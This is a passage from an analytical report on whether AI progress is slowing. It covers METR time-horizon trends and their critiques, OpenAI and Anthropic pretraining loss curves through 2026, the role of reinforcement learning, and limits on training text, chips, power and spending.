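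Without the older models, the curve's shape depends on a few releases from 2025. METR's horizon estimate rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to 94 minutes for o3 in April, a doubling time of 68 days. It then rose to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, a doubling time of 247 days. The apparent inflection point is uncertain because the interval for o3 ran from 48 to 165 minutes and the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 81 to 411. If o3's true horizon were 70 minutes, most of the slowdown would disappear. Ge and colleagues treated each estimate as exact when they fitted the sigmoid.

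A distant ceiling has almost no effect on early growth, and a better error measure would not have solved this deeper problem. Suppose horizons originally doubled every seven months and the ceiling is ten times today's level. Horizons have reached a tenth of the ceiling, so they now grow at 90% of their original rate, and the doubling time has risen from 7 months to 7/0.9, or 7.8 months. The table gives the same calculation for other ceilings.

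| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's level | Doubling time now | Time until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 months | None |
| 5 | 8.8 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 7.8 months | 22 months |
| 100 | 7.1 months | 46 months |
| No ceiling | 7 months | Never |

METR could not reliably detect the slowdown in the third row. Its original estimate of the doubling time was 196 days, with an interval from 162 to 223. The same proportional slowdown would raise that estimate to 218 days, which is still inside the interval. The interval also comes from nearly seven years of models, whereas a slowdown would show up first in the latest few.

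METR gives much the same reason for not fitting logistic curves at all. It writes that when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes". That seems right, and it applies equally to METR's own early sigmoid fit, which put the inflection point far in the future. That fit was not evidence of a distant ceiling, and Ge and colleagues were right to object to its use as an argument against a plateau.

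A sceptic still has a stronger argument than the preprint's. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and the longest is about 27 hours. If the ceiling were ten times that, at 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks), the inflection point would be about ten months away and today's measurements would look almost the same. The failure of the February forecast shows that growth had not levelled off by November 2026, but it provides very little information about growth in 2028.

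### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

Critics have also questioned the measurements. An error in them changes the measured growth rate only if the error grows or shrinks over time. If every estimate of how long a task takes humans is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the line on the logarithmic chart moves up without changing its slope. Such an error changes the date at which AI reaches a given level but not the doubling time. If every estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, dates would shift by about two years at the original doubling time of seven months, and by about one year at the current pace.

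*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, examined METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. METR treats these times as exact, though each is often based on only a few people, and it ignores failed attempts. Allowing for the uncertainty widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, since a task that some professionals fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

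The same reanalysis identifies one bias that could affect the trend, but its author could not test for it without more data from METR. The people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled. If so, METR's times for those tasks are shorter than they would be for people as skilled as those who did the easy ones. Only recent models have horizons in that range, so their horizons would look too short, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

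Errors in the long tasks matter more, and they could run in the opposite direction. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks that it expected to take people at least 8 hours, but it had human times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the other 26. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for the GPT-4 of November 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 two years later, a doubling time of 3.8 months. If the estimates are twice as long as they should be, so that the newest horizons are double their true values while the old ones are correct, the last figure falls to 160 minutes and the doubling time lengthens to 4.5 months. That would be a real change in the trend, but the doubling time would still be much shorter than the original seven months.

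Having few long tasks also makes the error bars wide. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 was more than twelve times the bottom. Running the models more often doesn't narrow the intervals much. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. METR needed more long tasks, and in May 2026 it marked all measurements above 16 hours on its existing task set as unreliable. A plateau that began above that level would have been hard to see until the harder tasks were available.

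Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption in METR's regression that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the regression's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve whose shape is estimated from the data, and fitted a single spline to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The spline predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did on all twelve of their measures.

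Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, however long they take people, so extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes requires much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some estimates moved outside METR's 95% intervals, though METR (2026) had considered it relatively unlikely that changes of this kind would have that effect. The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models.

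This objection mainly concerns how people read the level. Nguyen and Fithian write that they do not challenge the exponential growth. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting difficulty back into human time. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996, so the trend holds even for someone who distrusts hours as a unit.

METR's figures for 80% reliability show a similar trend to its 50% figures, and METR expects the same at higher reliability. This adds less support than it appears to, because the two trends come partly from the same numbers and should not count as two pieces of evidence. METR (2026) explains that the logistic regression has only two parameters per model and can't fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately. Doing better on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon.

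The most direct challenge to the trend comes from outside METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI. He extrapolates from general benchmark scores to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

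The difference in level is not very surprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them, and METR found that AI does worse on messier work. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. The slower growth would be more serious, since METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined. But a few months is a short period, Naam's 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and staff may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down the measured horizon. If the gap keeps widening for another year or two, METR's trend will be a poor guide to AI's usefulness at work, even if it remains accurate for the tasks METR uses.

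The connection between horizon and ability may weaken for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that their curve could turn flat or steep again beyond the present range of about 30 hours. In a flat stretch, horizons would jump with little real improvement in the models. In a steep stretch, horizons would seem to level off while models kept improving, and a fitted S-curve would show a plateau caused by the tasks rather than by slower AI progress.

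Cotra raises a related difficulty. A one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a project that takes months usually consists of shorter pieces. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make steady progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others doing it. Cotra doubts this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task.

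## OpenAI's pretraining record from 2022 to 2026

In late 2024 several people close to the leading AI companies said that pretraining had hit a wall. Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 show that they were largely right about OpenAI's own models. The company's pretraining loss hardly fell between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Its models still improved over those years, mainly through RL. In 2026 the loss started to fall again, faster than before.

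### The wall reports and GPT-4.5

On 9 November 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Two days later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He had been one of the best-known advocates of scaling, so people took him seriously. Bloomberg then reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. In December, Sutskever told a machine learning conference that pretraining in its current form would end because there is only one internet to train on.

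Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, took the reports as confirmation of his claim in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, that deep learning was hitting a wall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "there is no wall". OpenAI gave a more useful answer in December, when it announced o3, a reasoning model that scored far higher than its predecessors in mathematics and programming. That was evidence of continued progress in AI, but not in pretraining. The reports relied mostly on unnamed staff, and none of the companies published its loss, so outsiders couldn't settle the matter.

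Orion became GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and withdrew from its API that July. OpenAI has now reported GPT-4.5's loss as 0.876, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, that should cut the reducible loss by about 30%. If the fall of 0.034 was 30% of GPT-4's reducible loss, the reducible loss was only about 0.11, and the floor would be near 0.80. OpenAI's later models have losses well below 0.80, so the floor must be lower.

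GPT-4.5 therefore seems to have improved less than expected for its compute, as the press reports suggested. The calculation is rough, since the law's constants were fitted to other text and a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may hide part of the gain. But any shortfall came from a problem with that training run or its methods, not from a limit on pretraining itself.

### The published loss curves

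In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) compares pretraining to training a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Pachocki published the company's pretraining losses partly to propose shared limits on training. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and from an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

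| OpenAI model | Released | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Late 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | Unreleased | 0.732 | – |

A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. The figure rose to 40% for GPT-4, 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48% for the internal model. (These are geometric means, because the loss averages logarithms.)

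METR fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and METR now puts it between four and ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

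The figure of 0.022 a year also overstates progress in the middle of the record. GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, but o3's, two years later, was less than 0.01 below GPT-4's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and says the recovery began with GPT-5.3. The later GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. So most of the improvement since GPT-4 came in a few months of 2026.

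However, the 13 losses probably come from fewer than 13 attempts at better pretraining. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI built them on the same base model or on close relatives. Losses can stay flat because a company tried to improve its base model and failed, or because it put its effort elsewhere. OpenAI did try at least once, with GPT-4.5.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents it as a response to OpenAI's. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper. Anthropic also measured the loss on its own code, so people can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels, as the Japanese news site oaoage notes in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

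| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
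| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss also stayed level, but only for eight months, across three versions of Claude Sonnet. It fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then 0.025 a year to Mythos Preview and 0.031 a year to Fable 5.2. This acceleration is mild compared with OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR interprets the curve in much the same way and attributes part of the difference to how flat OpenAI's loss was before 2026. Anthropic's unreleased models may be improving faster. Their loss fell from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, as much in three months as the released models' loss had fallen in the five months to September.

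### Ability rose while the loss stayed flat

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on AECI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. The loss describes the base model before RL begins, so neither RL nor extra reasoning when the model answers a question changes it. Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same loss.

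GPT-4.5 is useful to compare with o3 because it had the better base model, while o3 had far more RL. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.026 lower than o3's, but its AECI score was 12 points lower. Better pretraining still helped, since a fall in loss of only 0.028 raised the score by 10 points over GPT-4o's. According to the software company Weights & Biases, members of the GPT-4.5 team had argued that small improvements in loss can have disproportionately large effects on what a model does.

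Epoch AI points out that within a few months of the 2024 change in RL, developers also began to spend more compute on each answer and to let models write out long chains of reasoning, which makes the effects hard to separate. One of the four measures it examined, an index built from a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In that test a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent RL training had not focused on. The gains from RL may therefore have been largest on the kinds of tasks developers trained for. But the WeirdML scores followed a single straight line, so progress on that test didn't slow during the stall in pretraining either.

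### Why the loss began to fall again

The least dramatic explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind and caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also built up computing power that it had not yet used for pretraining. Once it had solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated research and do several larger training runs in quick succession. Outsiders usually estimate that the biggest runs take three to four months, which fits the five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw calls this catch-up explanation the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

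The scaling law supports this account, since at the field's usual growth in effective compute the reducible loss (the part above the floor) should fall by about 30% a year. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, but it must be below the internal model's 0.732. From a loss of 0.88, roughly GPT-5.5's, the expected fall over the next year is about 0.17 if the floor is 0.3, 0.11 if it is 0.5 and 0.05 if it is 0.7. The recent pace of 0.156 a year is within that range, while the earlier 0.022 is far below it. On these numbers, the earlier slow progress needs more explanation than the recent fast progress, though the law's constants were fitted to other text and could be wrong for code.

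Anthropic's loss curve is also consistent with a backlog at OpenAI. Anthropic had no long stall, so it had no backlog to work through, and its loss dropped less suddenly. But its loss did fall somewhat faster in 2026, which OpenAI's backlog can't explain. Larger training runs don't seem to be the reason. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. That limit is about five times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms.

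Other companies have also found ways to pretrain models with much less compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports that the start-up matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The run cost around $0.5 million and used half as much compute as OpenAI had needed for GPT-3 in 2020. So there was a lot of room for better methods, whether people or AI found them.

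A second explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that AI ability at Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own research work. But in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The timing also counts against AI's research work as the main cause of OpenAI's sudden break, because OpenAI must have developed the methods for a model released in early 2026 largely during 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. AI's contribution is more plausible for the late-2026 models, and Pachocki expects the larger effect in the future. The post suggests that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come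 as soon as 2027.

Third, the break may be partly a product of the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small. The small size matters less because OpenAI scored every model on the same text. If that text is unusually easy, it is easy for all of them, so the differences between models stay fairly reliable.

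A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could have a bigger effect. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, so each token covers a little more text and is a little harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be 0.96 in the new tokens. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent shortfall could disappear. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the stall began with GPT-4o in 2024, not GPT-4 in 2023. The tokenizer change can't explain a break in 2026, though, because it was made in 2024.

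The content of the training data might make OpenAI's curve, which is measured on code, exaggerate the general improvement. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. If OpenAI raised that share sharply in 2026, the loss on code would fall faster than the loss on other text. Anthropic's curve also comes from code, so it doesn't rule this out. But it makes it unlikely that the faster progress is purely an artefact, since a different company with different models and a different test set also saw faster progress in 2026.

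On this evidence, the backlog best explains why OpenAI's break was so sharp. Better algorithms, some perhaps found with AI's help, probably account for the smaller speed-up that both companies share. METR's method may also make the change look more abrupt than it was, because a fit with two straight segments always gives a single break date, even if the true curve bends gradually.

Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If the new models lie on the old curve, OpenAI only trained bigger models, and if they lie below it, its methods improved. OpenAI could test this directly by training one small model with its 2023 methods and another with its 2026 methods, using the same compute for each. Measuring losses on ordinary prose in bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, would expose most artefacts. Pretraining end dates and the results of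 abandoned runs would show whether OpenAI's progress had stopped or had continued without reaching a product.

Separating AI's contribution from the backlog is harder, because both lead to better algorithms. If the backlog drove the recent progress, the loss should fall more slowly in 2027 as the backlog runs out, whereas progress driven by AI should continue or speed up. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 in about April 2027 at the recent pace, but not until late 2029 at the pace before 2026. A deliberate delay could also slow progress and be mistaken for the backlog running out. Anthropic, for example, has postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

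### Was reinforcement learning a one-time gain?

If RL carried progress through the stall, a sceptic might argue that it can't do so again. In 2024 developers spent very little compute on RL compared with pretraining, so they could increase it fast. Suppose RL began at 1% of pretraining compute and grew tenfold every four months, as OpenAI reported between o1 and o3. It would equal pretraining after eight months. From then on RL could grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. At Genewein and colleagues' rates for spending and hardware, the budget would grow a little under fourfold a year, compared with a thousandfold a year for RL during the catch-up.

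On this view, the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was a one-time gain. Time horizons would then go back to doubling about every seven months, less than a year ahead of the old trend. This argument is better than a general appeal to S-curves because it includes a cause and a date. Hobbs and colleagues also put the date at about 2026.

ryan_greenblatt (2025) found in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 days over the longer term. Progress had become perhaps 50% faster, but very large increases in RL had not produced any very large jumps.

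The predicted slowdown has not happened so far. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months at the beginning of 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, and Kinniment and colleagues found almost the same pace in November. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3.5 hours on METR's revised tasks in August 2025. If horizons had doubled every seven months from there, they would have reached about 16 hours by November 2026, but the best public models reached 27 hours.

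That result doesn't refute the argument about RL, because pretraining recovered in the same year. RL's contribution could have shrunk while pretraining made up the difference. Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. If pretraining progress became several times faster and overall progress didn't speed up, something else may have slowed down. OpenAI's scores are at least consistent with this. They rose by 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, or about 24 a year, and by 27 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 17 a year.

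In a preliminary research note on 5 December 2026, METR suggested a different explanation for the missing break: models differ both in the quality of the base model and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason for longer. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. The balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time, so a break in one need not appear in their combined effect. This seems plausible, but it leaves open whether the gains from using more tokens are now running out.

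Comparing models with nearly the same loss is one way to isolate those gains. Claude Fable 5.1, released two months after Fable 5, had almost the same loss but scored 4.7 points higher. That is a faster rate than the 10.5 points Anthropic gained in eight months between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Two releases are weak evidence, and some of the gain may come from training changes other than RL. Still, this is the opposite of what one would expect if RL had stopped improving models by mid-2026.

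The pattern across companies also fits a lasting change in the rate of improvement better than a single jump. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's rate of improvement on ECI roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. Neither company sped up twice. Many people credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with research, but it might instead reflect a later adoption of large-scale RL. In that case, Anthropic may be where OpenAI was in 2025, and its present pace is a poor guide to how fast RL can push progress once every company has adopted it. However, both companies' rates looked roughly constant after the change. If the speedup were a temporary catch-up that had ended, OpenAI's rate should have been the first to return to its old level.

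The prediction therefore remains open for 2027. The clearest sign of a fade would be if several releases on the same base model gained little, and new models improved only when their base model did. If the loss also began to level off, overall progress would slow.

Pretraining had stalled at OpenAI, as Sutskever and the press said, but language models kept improving, contrary to Marcus's conclusion. Sceptics can fairly reply that the companies were lucky that RL on reasoning became productive just as pretraining stopped improving, and that they may not find a substitute next time. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, even a second stall in pretraining would not cause a plateau.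 A shortage of chips or money would be more serious because it could slow pretraining and RL at the same time.

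## The supply of text, chips and money

AI companies can't keep raising their spending on computing power at the present rate for much longer. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest about 80% more in 2026 than in 2025. Three more years of such growth would bring their annual total to about 11% of US GDP. Developers have found several ways around the shortage of text, which many people expected to run out first. When inputs grow more slowly, AI progress will slow too unless methods improve faster. It is disputed whether they can do so without fast-growing compute.

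### Forecasts that text would run out

Each year, the amount of text on the web grows by 3% while the compute used for pretraining quadruples, according to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast when the largest training runs would use up the supply of text.

The updated version of the study estimates that Google indexes about 250 billion web pages. Its median estimate for the text on these pages is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Filtering out poor text leaves 10–40% of this, but developers can train on the same text more than once, which brings the useful supply back to about 400 trillion tokens. At the time of the update, the largest training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a single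 training run would need the whole supply between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

The forecast can't be judged yet, because December 2026 is only the beginning of that window. At 20 tokens per parameter, the usual ratio since Chinchilla, a training run of C operations needs √(20C/6) tokens. The largest run Epoch AI lists, xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so by this formula it would need 41 trillion tokens, a tenth of the supply. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would need the whole supply by about mid-2028, as Villalobos and colleagues expected. But most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, which corresponds to at most 18 trillion tokens.

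Villalobos and colleagues wrongly forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, an estimate cited in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). Researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages can train models better than hand-picked sources do, which made much more text usable.

Text could also run out before 2028. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only a small part of their parameters for each token. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that such models may learn best from about 240 tokens per parameter in use, twelve times the usual number. A training run of 4 × 10^27 operations, only eight times as many as Grok 4's, would then need 400 trillion tokens. That is more than all the unfiltered text in Common Crawl, the main public archive of web pages.

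### How developers have stretched the supply

The cheapest remedy is to use the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how much repetition is worth. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted this formula to their results:

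D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would do as much good. The constant R* came out at about 15, which gives the following values:

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
| 40 | 14.9 × U |
| Unlimited | 16 × U |

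The benefit of repetition therefore has a limit, which in practice is lower than 16. Models trained on the same text 44 times did worse than the formula predicts, because they began to memorise the text instead of learning from it, and their loss started to rise partway through training.

Kim and colleagues reduced this problem with two old techniques. They penalised large parameter values about 30 times more heavily than usual, and they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, the combination matches what the standard recipe, which already includes repetition, would achieve with 5.17 times as much text. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, this gain would postpone a shortage by a little under two years. However, the main experiments used only 200 million tokens, so applying the result at a scale 100,000 times larger is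 an extrapolation. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that another type of model, which learns to restore hidden parts of a text, also benefits more from repeated data. Both approaches need less text but more compute, so they help only while compute is plentiful.

Other kinds of data can substitute for prose. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in computer code could double the effective amount of training text, even when they tested the model only on ordinary language. Epoch AI expected images, audio and video to perhaps triple the data available by 2030. Private messages and closed social media also hold a great deal of text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using it would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but doing so would violate users' privacy on a huge scale.

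AI models can write plenty of training text themselves. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The difficulty is quality, since the output of models trained repeatedly on their own text tends to become more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text helps, and so does checking the output. Synthetic data has therefore worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where checking is easier.

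RL on tasks with checkable answers reduces the need for human-written text the most. A developer needs a problem and a program that checks solutions, but no human solution for the model to copy. The model can attempt each problem thousands of times, and the cost is mostly compute.

Companies also pay experts to write solutions, grade answers and design tasks, reportedly spending billions of dollars a year. Their work can't replace the web in volume. If a company spent $5 billion on experts at $50 an hour, and they typed 40 words a minute without a break, they would produce 240 billion words, or about 300 billion tokens. That is less than 0.1% of the useful supply that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. Expert data is valuable because it covers things people rarely write down, such as the intermediate steps of difficult work.

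Text has no equally good substitute in areas where checking an answer is slow or expensive. Nobody can tell within minutes whether a business strategy, a diplomatic proposal or a five-year research plan was sound. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that the success of synthetic data in mathematics would carry over to such areas, and thought that AI would eventually have to learn from real-world experiments. Most languages other than English also have far too little text for today's training methods. A shortage of text would therefore probably slow progress in some areas long before others, with software, where METR measures time horizons, among the last to slow.

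### Chips, power and construction time

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a 10,000-fold increase in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The growth rate is less certain for the past two years because companies have stopped publishing the details needed to estimate it. Anthropic's fairly small training runs suggest that some leading developers may already have fallen below the trend.

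Chip production is growing more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

Training compute has outgrown chip production partly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI found that their length grew by a factor of 1.4 a year and expects it to reach a useful limit of about nine months in around 2027. Rather than plan a longer run, a company would do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold. Outside estimates usually put OpenAI's runs at three to four months, which would leave more room to lengthen them.

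The leading developers have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world total about threefold. At those rates, two companies with a 20% share would have 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production.

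Producing more chips takes longer as the scale increases. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated the time between planning an expansion and using it:

| Compute investment | What the company has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
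| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, so longer lead times delay each later expansion. Epoch AI expected this to push back the date when a company first owns a trillion dollars' worth of compute from about 2030, on the earlier trend, to about 2035.

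That slowdown has not appeared in the leading companies' spending. When Epoch AI made the forecast, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* now puts that growth at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Construction can also be faster than the table suggests. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since.

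The supply of chips is tight. The price of renting a chip normally falls by about 30% a year, but it rose by about 30% over four months in early 2026, as Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Buyers wanted more compute than they could get, whereas fast aircraft had too few buyers.

Electricity, like chips, is a limit because it takes years to add. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects to use a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI earlier estimated that chip supply would allow a single training run of 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 operations in 2030. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest runs would reach the lower figure in late 2028 and the upper one in early 2031. The physical limits therefore allow a few more years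 of growth at the full rate, but not another decade.

### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's time horizons. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is the quality of the methods, so A × C is effective compute. In the second equation, which describes research, methods improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments (E), and β reflects how much harder it gets to find good ideas as methods improve.

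When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If training and experimental compute also grow together, the result is:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it at about 0.45, so ten times the compute would make the horizon 2.8 times as long. If the factors that multiply compute growth are constant, halving compute growth also halves horizon growth.

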